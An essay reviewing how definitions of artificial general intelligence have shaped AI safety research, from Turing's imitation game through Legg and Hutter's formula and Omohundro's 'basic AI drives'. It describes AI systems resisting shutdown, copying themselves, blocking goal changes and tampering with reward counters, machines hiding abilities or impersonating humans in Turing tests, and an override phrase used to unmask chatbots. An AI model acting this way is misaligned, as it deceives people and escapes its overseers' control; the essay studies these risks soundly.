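# How definitions of artificial general intelligence have shaped AI safety research

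## What a definition of general intelligence can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, unlike AI that only plays chess or only sorts photographs. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and much of this research has concerned general systems that did not yet exist. Researchers have to work from a description of such systems, so the wording of that description may matter a good deal.

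There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, traces much of the apparent disagreement about its arrival date to differences in what forecasters mean by the term. One forecaster may mean a machine that converses like a person, and another a machine that can replace most office workers. Their predicted dates can differ by decades even if they agree on how fast the technology is advancing. It is less clear whether these differences in definition have also changed what safety researchers do.

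### Operational definitions

An operational definition states which observation or measurement would settle whether something qualifies. For example, a gifted child could be defined as one who scores above 130 on a particular test. The idea goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts how his laboratory reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new ones and ask what they were measuring. His favourite example was length, which a carpenter measures by laying a ruler along a plank, while an astronomer measures the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman held that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts, and that they may share a name only if both procedures give the same number wherever both apply.

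Psychologists adopted the method enthusiastically. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, measured hunger as the time since the last feeding. This gave him a variable he could control in experiments, though he never denied that hunger is also a feeling. Philosophers objected to the stronger doctrine that a concept means nothing more than its measurement, because then nobody could ask whether the measurement is any good. Later psychologists mostly treated operational definitions as provisional tools.

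Both problems apply to AGI. People can know that a system has passed a test and still doubt that passing amounts to general intelligence. The tests also don't meet Bridgman's condition for sharing a name, because the same system can pass one and fail another.

### What the main families count

The clearest way to sort the definitions is by what each counts as an achievement. The oldest count passing for human. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine has to answer typed questions so well that the questioner takes it for a person. Other definitions count achieving goals. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that this definition deliberately avoids using humans as the yardstick.

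A third group of definitions uses paid work as the measure. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a study of the values behind AGI definitions, groups this test with OpenAI's 2018 charter, which uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". The study also includes a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar to give a machine $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million within several months.

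Definitions of "transformative AI" are based on its effect on history. *AGI*, a short guide by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, explains the term as AI that causes a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. A system with fairly narrow abilities could cause such a change if they were the right ones, while a very capable system would not if nobody used it.

The remaining families of definitions are based on the machine's abilities. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates how well a system performs and across how many kinds of task, and grades its autonomy separately. Because the levels exclude physical tasks, a system could reach the highest one and still fail Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which is to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

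*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses tests adapted from human psychology to compare a system's cognitive profile with that of a well-educated adult. Under this definition, great strength in one ability does not make up for a gap in another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google researchers, likewise starts from a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that developers can achieve skill at almost any task with enough training data, so he instead measures how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for.

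*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) groups definitions differently, into four families: breadth of tasks, transfer to new tasks, lists of capabilities, and a single mechanism supposed to underlie them all. This scheme suits people who want to know what to build next, but it has no family for definitions based on historical impact, which depends on the world as much as on the machine.

### One claim of arrival, several verdicts

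The families would matter little if they agreed in practice. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, set out to show that they do not, with a framework for judging whether a definition is fit to support a public ruling that AGI has arrived. It scores a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
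- whether the definition requires breadth, over a range of domains that nobody can adjust after seeing a system's results;
- whether it states what part autonomy plays;
- whether it specifies the comparison, for instance which humans and at what tasks;
- whether the rule keeps a comparable meaning over time.

A separate, unscored audit covers who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones chooses not to combine any of this into a total.

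The definitions based on cognitive profiles and efficient learning did best, each rating high on three of the five criteria and partial on the other two. The definition in OpenAI's charter rated partial on all five. The audit found that a laboratory with a stake in the outcome had written it and that nobody was responsible for certifying the result. The popular definition of AGI as whatever outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks did worst, rating partial on one criterion and low on four, largely because whoever claims to have met it can choose both the tasks and the humans used for comparison.

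Aguilera Briones then assessed the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they do better than a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, not any one person's statement, and the verdicts on it rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
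| Performance on chosen tasks | Certifiable | Holds if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
| Paid work | Undecided | No evidence of broad replacement of workers |
| Level of performance and breadth | Not certified | Morris and colleagues' scale put the systems at "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI |
| Human cognitive profile | Not certified | Serious gaps, notably in long-term memory |
| Efficient learning | Not certified | The best 2025 competition entry scored 24 percent on private puzzles that people find easy |
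| Nothing (the view that no single definition is possible or desirable) | No ruling | The position supplies no threshold |

The claim sounds authoritative because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, but they require a system to match such an adult across the whole profile of abilities, which is much harder than outperforming one on many separate tasks. Newer systems may well be judged differently, but more evidence about them will not settle which requirement should count.

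Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and calls the result a plausibility argument that nobody else has yet tested. Other people might score differently, and a criterion that rewards breadth is bound to favour definitions that require it. The split verdict is more reliable than the scores because any reader can check it by comparing what the definitions require.

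### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

People can disagree about the meaning of a word for generations without being confused. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher Gallie (1956) explained how, using an imaginary sport similar to skittles but with no points or referees. The teams compete to be "the champions", which means only that they have played the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each has loyal supporters who call it the true champion and use real arguments to try to win over the undecided. No general rule could settle which team is best. Gallie thought that disputes about art, democracy and social justice work in much the same way.

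Gallie set seven conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must name an achievement that people value. The achievement must be complex, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders without absurdity. It must also be open to changes that nobody can foresee as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its usage. But a dispute could meet these five conditions through mere confusion, for example if the sides were using one name for different things. So Gallie added that all sides must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

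AGI meets the first five conditions fairly well. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. People rank the components of intelligence differently, and the goal has shifted as machines have improved. Morris and colleagues reviewed rival definitions before offering their own.

It is doubtful that AGI has an exemplar in Gallie's sense. Human intelligence is the natural candidate, and most of the families of definitions use it as their measure. But Legg and Hutter set out to avoid measuring intelligence against humans, and someone who defines AI by its effect on history need not refer to the human mind. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, treats the exemplar as the key to Gallie's theory and complains that other interpreters play it down. If Evnine is right,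 AGI is at best a partial case. It is also unclear whether the rivalry between definitions does any good. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the focus on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, although they too regard the disagreement as a sign of conflicting values.

If people are merely confused about what "AGI" means, Bridgman's remedy of giving each measurement its own name should end the dispute. If AGI is instead an essentially contested concept, each side would keep insisting that its own meaning is the important one. Legg and Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence by 2007 and the argument continued, which slightly favours Gallie's account of contested concepts. But the term "AGI" now attracts investment, and people might fight over it whether or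 not they were confused about its meaning. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all seven of Gallie's conditions and relies only on the prediction that evidence about capabilities will not settle the dispute.

### How a definition can affect safety research

A definition can determine what kind of system researchers imagine, and so which failures they study. Researchers who picture an agent pursuing goals in any environment will worry that it may resist being shut down, because that would keep it from its goals. If they instead picture software that does most office work, they may be quicker to think of unemployment, or of a million copies making the same mistake.

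Google DeepMind's safety plan is direct evidence of this effect. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) chose one of the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say that because of this choice, their plan covers conversational systems, systems that act on their own and some aspects of self-improvement, but leaves goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence for future work.

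When a contract, company policy or law attaches a consequence to AGI, the definition also determines when someone has to act. Fletcher and Khan observe that such a threshold in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft changes both companies' incentives even while the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay or vagueness. This affects safety researchers indirectly, because someone has to measure whatever the rule specifies.

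The other way a definition can affect safety research is through money and staff. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists a $10 billion partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2023 and a further OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, both with AGI as a stated aim. The sums show that investors will pay for the goal, but not that any particular wording of it influenced them. The money also went to a company that builds AI, so it is only loosely relevant to safety research.

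The influence described so far, from definition to research, could easily run the other way. Researchers with a favourite method may adopt whichever definition makes that method look central. Companies may choose definitions that make their products look good. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accuse AI developers of "privileging definitions convenient for benchmarking or selling products". Or advances in AI may drive both the definitions and the research. The revival of neural networks in the 2010s, for example, did not require a new definition of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's argument that the availability of hardware suited to parallel computation was key to that revival.

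The most direct evidence for telling these explanations apart is researchers' own statements that a definition set their scope, but people give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, and a stated definition is seldom the only reason. Shah and colleagues also limited their plan to foundation models, the large general-purpose models their employer was already building. They excluded accidental mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle them. They also excluded structural risks, which arise between many people or systems with no single one at fault, because these often require new norms or institutions. They concentrated on precautions that developers could apply quickly to existing systems because they thought powerful AI plausible by 2030. The chosen level of AGI therefore explains part of the plan's scope, and the available technology and the expected date explain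 much of the rest.

A definition cannot have caused a research agenda that was already under way, though it may have kept the agenda going. Even when the definition came first, a new kind of AI system may have prompted both the definition and the agenda. If people chose a definition because it suited their interests, they would probably change it when those interests changed. Aguilera Briones records those interests in an audit but, sensibly, does not infer a motive from them.

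The clearest evidence of a definition's influence comes from cases where the definition changes and little else does. If the research then continues as before, the definition had little influence on it. There is reason to expect this fairly often. Aguilera Briones, who otherwise gives definitions great importance, concedes that researchers work on deceptive behaviour, keeping AI systems correctable and supervising increasingly capable systems without deciding whether a system counts as AGI. METR lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks of AGI, and adds that weaker systems could pose the same risks to a lesser degree. Researchers can therefore study these risks without knowing where AGI begins.

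## Machines that pass for human, 1950–1996

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) because he did not want to define thinking. He wrote that if the meaning of "think" came from ordinary usage, one might as well answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll. He replaced that question with a game whose results people could observe and count.

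### The imitation game

The first version of the game has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room and sends the other two typed questions to find out which is the woman. The woman tries to help, while the man tries to cause a mistake, for instance by claiming to have long hair. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's place, and most people since have understood the test as one of telling a human from a machine.

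Answers were typed so that the machine's body would not count against it, since Turing saw no reason to penalise a machine for being unable to "shine in beauty competitions". The questions could cover almost any subject. In his examples, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute over an addition but gets it wrong by 100. Turing did not remark on the error, but he explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose because its accuracy would give it away, so a machine might have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

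Turing admitted that a machine might do badly at the imitation game because it thought very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but thought it would not matter if a machine could play well anyway. The game could therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it does not.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. These computers would store about a billion binary digits, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the machine then working at Manchester. He also thought that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Turing offered the 70 percent figure only as a prediction, though people often treat it as a pass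 mark.

Turing left much of the imitation game's procedure open, including whether the interrogators should be experts. His purpose may explain this. According to an introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his friend the logician Robin Gandy remembered the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take intelligent machines seriously. The paper mentions danger mainly as a bad reason for doubting that machines can think. Turing wrote that some people hope machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful, and he suggested that these people needed consolation more than refutation.

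### Warnings that did not depend on the game

Turing said more about the danger on 15 May 1951, in the third of five BBC radio talks by British computing pioneers. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, notes that the speakers repeatedly assured listeners that their work would not lead to "electronic brains", and that Turing was something of an exception. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing thought that people should "feel greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept such machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme at about the same time, saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers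 and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician known for his work on control and communication in animals and machines, worried about much weaker systems. His example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a program that played checkers (draughts). The program analysed records of earlier games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that people were wrong to think that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. Turing had criticised a similar view, but Wiener presented his conclusion as a warning.

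Part of the danger was speed, because a machine need not be more intelligent than its operators to finish a task before they understand what it is doing. Even if they could switch it off, they might not know in time that they should. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

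The other part was the goal itself. Wiener imagined a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better make certain that the goal they give it is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

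The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a far more capable machine. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in a few sentences that such a machine would set off a rapid series of improvements in machine intelligence. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
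2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not spell out the fourth step. Chalmers (2010) supplies it in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, and adds the condition that each machine must actually do what it is capable of. A disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could interrupt the sequence. Chalmers also points out that the argument assumes people can measure intelligence and compare it across systems.

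The third step follows almost by definition, so a critic has to dispute either that anyone can build the first machine or that the improvements would continue at a useful rate. Good said little about either point. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost might make it ultraintelligent, but he did not defend the figure. The argument also does not rule out that each improvement would be harder to find than the last, in which case progress might slow long before an explosion.

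Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is his warning, and Chalmers leaves it out when he quotes the passage. Good didn't explain how to make a machine docile, and most of his paper is about how brains store memories and meanings. He was also eager to see the machine built. In his opening sentence, he claimed that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Still, he acknowledged that its value to the world might be negative and that the human race might become redundant.

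None of these arguments depends on a machine that can pass for a person. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't converse. Good expected his machine to be fluent, but mainly so that a teacher could instruct it quickly and later learn from it. If it played the imitation game, it would have to hide most of its ability. His definition is much closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called superintelligence than to Turing's test.

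### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

Conversation with machines raised a different concern, that people would trust a program because it seemed to understand them. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and used simple rules to turn the statement into a question, without understanding what the words meant. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family.

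Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in his program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might eventually treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain jobs, including those of judges and therapists, even if the computers appeared to do them well.

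This risk was almost the opposite of Good's, since the machine was weak and the danger came from what people believed about it. Turing's definition was only partly responsible for bringing it to light. His test relies on human judgement, so it was natural to ask how easily that judgement goes wrong. But Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and confided in it anyway, so people can misplace their trust in a machine without mistaking it for a person.

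The Loebner Prize, founded by the American businessman Hugh Loebner, turned Turing's idea into a regular contest from 1991. It gave an annual award to the program that the judges found most humanlike, whether or not it passed, and reserved a larger prize for one that did. At the first contest, the judges could discuss only one topic with each contestant. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, which made it hard to tell a failure to understand from a joke. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that such a contest encouraged tricks more than progress in AI. An entrant could gain more from adding typing errors and changes of subject than from work on machine reasoning.

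No organised safety research programme seems to have grown out of any of this before 1996. Good complained that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and Chalmers reports that Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time and that later discussion took place mostly outside universities. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, took up the problem starting from Good's idea. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It would be unfair to blame Turing's definition for the long delay, because Wiener and Good had described the dangers without using his test, and their work did not produce a research programme either. The machines of the time were so limited that few people can have thought the work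 urgent.

### How machines passed the test

Turing's forecast for 2000 was about 25 years early. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, first did well in an easier two-party version of the test, where the interrogator talks to either a person or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for human 54 percent of the time. Turing's three-party version lets the interrogator compare a machine directly with a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first good evidence of machines passing this version.

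They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, half of them as the interrogator. In each round, the interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The software delayed the AI systems' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median of eight messages each.

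Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and background facts such as recent news. Others also received a persona. The persona for the Prolific group was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used some slang, left out full stops and usually replied in fewer than five words. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

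| System | Both groups | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, meaning that the system's score is not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, and GPT-4.5 outscored the people it competed against by a statistically significant margin in both groups. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since it required the machine to win only 30 percent of the time. Without the persona, both newer models met that threshold when the two groups are combined, but neither met it with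 the students alone.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, so it may have been the prompt's writer, rather than the model, who passed the test. Jones and Bergen had also picked this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. They consider the distinction unimportant, because a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Their argument is good when the concern is fraud, since a fraudster would use whichever prompt worked, but weaker when the aim is to measure intelligence, because a human chose the persona.

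The interrogators' behaviour is another reason to doubt that they were measuring intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human, and the persona prompt included an instruction not to pretend to know a lot. Turing had foreseen this when he suggested that a machine could make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test directly measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it.

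For safety researchers, the experiment measured the risk of impersonation in short conversations. It also weakened the hope that experience would protect people, because participants who used chatbots every day or studied language models were not consistently better at spotting them. Participants did better when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions than when they asked about human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn such techniques, and running longer games to learn more about whether a model could keep up a deception for as long as a serious fraud requires.

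But this line of research predates the result. The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned about "counterfeit people" in 2023, and Jones and Bergen cite work on AI deception and persuasion from 2023 and 2024. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contained a rule that people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Passing for human also doesn't show that a model can change someone's beliefs or talk them out of their money, so researchers have to test those abilities separately. In April 2025, shortly after the experiment appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities tracked under its main safety policy and left the problem to its other rules.

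## General intelligence as goal achievement, 1997–2014

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud warned that two future technologies could destabilise relations between armed states. One was molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build goods, weapons and copies of themselves. The other was AI that could do any factory or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

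Gubrud described AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to think. It had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

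The danger Gubrud described follows from this definition. During the Cold War, people had limited the arms race because they got tired, made mistakes and resisted fighting in senseless wars. A fully automated war machine would remove those limits. It could also build more factories like itself, so a country that started late might soon face two and then four times as many weapons as it had. Rivals would feel pressure to build first and perhaps to strike first. Gubrud knew the argument that machines would escape human control, but he found a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself" more frightening. He proposed inspections, a ban on weapons in orbit and eventually a single international security system. This risk is structural because it arises between states even if every machine does what its owner intends.

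The term spread from a different source. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was not especially fond of the phrase but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" implied that existing systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

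By Goertzel's account, he and Pennachin chose the name "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish their goal from narrow systems such as chess programs, not out of concern about risk. He conceded that "general" was a poor word, since every real system will be better at some problems than others. Legg soon suggested something more precise.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and computer programs. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks a person against other people. They started from psychologists' informal definitions, identified achieving goals in many environments as what those definitions shared, and expressed it mathematically.

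In their scheme, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The scheme covers a wide range of tasks because the environment can give rewards for anything, such as winning at chess or solving a puzzle. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

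The measure combines an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
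- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up all the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

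There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which recommends the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

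To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest and none in the other two, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
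| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.20** |

The specialist scores higher despite failing completely in two of the three environments. The generalist would need a reward of about 0.62 in every environment to match it. "Generality" here is a weighted average, so an agent can have a high score without being good at many things. Adding more environments would not necessarily change this, because their weights never sum to more than 1, so perfect performance in a single 2-bit environment always earns at least a quarter of the highest possible score.

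A specialised system scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure only if its speciality is simple to describe. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter show that even a crude learning program, which only records which actions tended to bring rewards, would score higher.

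An environment's simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language alters an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices. But even a few bits can change an agent's score substantially. If another language gave the three environments lengths of 5, 3 and 2 bits, the specialist's score would fall to 0.03 while the generalist's would stay at 0.20.

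*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair, because the number puzzle shows that people who write intelligence tests prefer simple patterns, and that is a weak reason to think simple environments matter more.

Another objection is that achieving goals shows power as much as intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, complains that such a definition makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the formula, because Stalin succeeded in one environment and the formula averages over all of them. The formula also uses expected reward, so luck doesn't count. The objection applies more to the verbal definition, the one people usually quote.

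### AIXI, the ideal agent

The formula grew out of earlier work on an ideal agent. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice given what it has seen. It works as follows:

1. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of environments that predicted them well and lowers the others.
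3. For each action it could take next, it works out all the possible futures in all those environments, and how likely each one is.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed with AIXI at the top. Their definition of intelligence therefore followed from a theory of how an ideal machine would work.

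Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact Υ, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Even if one could, AIXI's third step would take an impossible amount of computing. The measure also describes systems as more or less intelligent without setting a threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter do not know how a person would score, and they suggest that people might not do especially well against some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

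Legg and Hutter planned to approximate their universal intelligence measure in later work by testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments, with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. Legg and Veness attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their stated reason was that without a precise definition, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. Legg was by then at DeepMind, an AI company he had co-founded.

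Legg and Hutter described a problem that later concerned safety researchers, though safety was not the purpose of their 2007 definition. A perfect agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They thought a separate system for judging the agent's success would be more realistic, but left it out to keep the framework simple.

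### From goals to dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, also thought of intelligence as the ability to bring about preferred outcomes. His essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) explains how to measure this ability, using the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. If that fraction is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted ten bits of optimisation power, because it takes ten halvings to narrow all possible outcomes down to that fraction.

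Yudkowsky divided this power by the resources used, so that a wasteful search would not count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter disagreed, and would accept a gigantic table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) adopted Yudkowsky's version as a working definition but admitted it was imprecise. By then Muehlhauser ran the same institute, which had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

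Such definitions had a fairly clear appeal for people worried about AI, because predicting a machine quite unlike a person requires a definition that doesn't assume a person. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky dismissed the dictionary and psychological definitions in Legg's catalogue as black boxes with human parts inside. But such definitions cannot have been the original source of his worry, because the institute had started from I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion seven years before Legg and Hutter published their paper.

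In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out what having a goal would lead a powerful machine to do. He presented the argument in March 2008 at the first conference on AGI, so people with these concerns at least had somewhere to meet under the new name. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and said that his argument did not depend on how the system was built.

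Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. Extra computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess. None of this requires malice or a survival instinct. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

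The robot's behaviour also depends on exactly how its designers state the goal. If the goal is a high number in the memory register that counts its wins, the robot can raise the number without playing, which it would have no reason to do if the goal were to win actual games. Legg and Hutter had set aside a similar case, but Omohundro treated this one as a mistake that designers could avoid.

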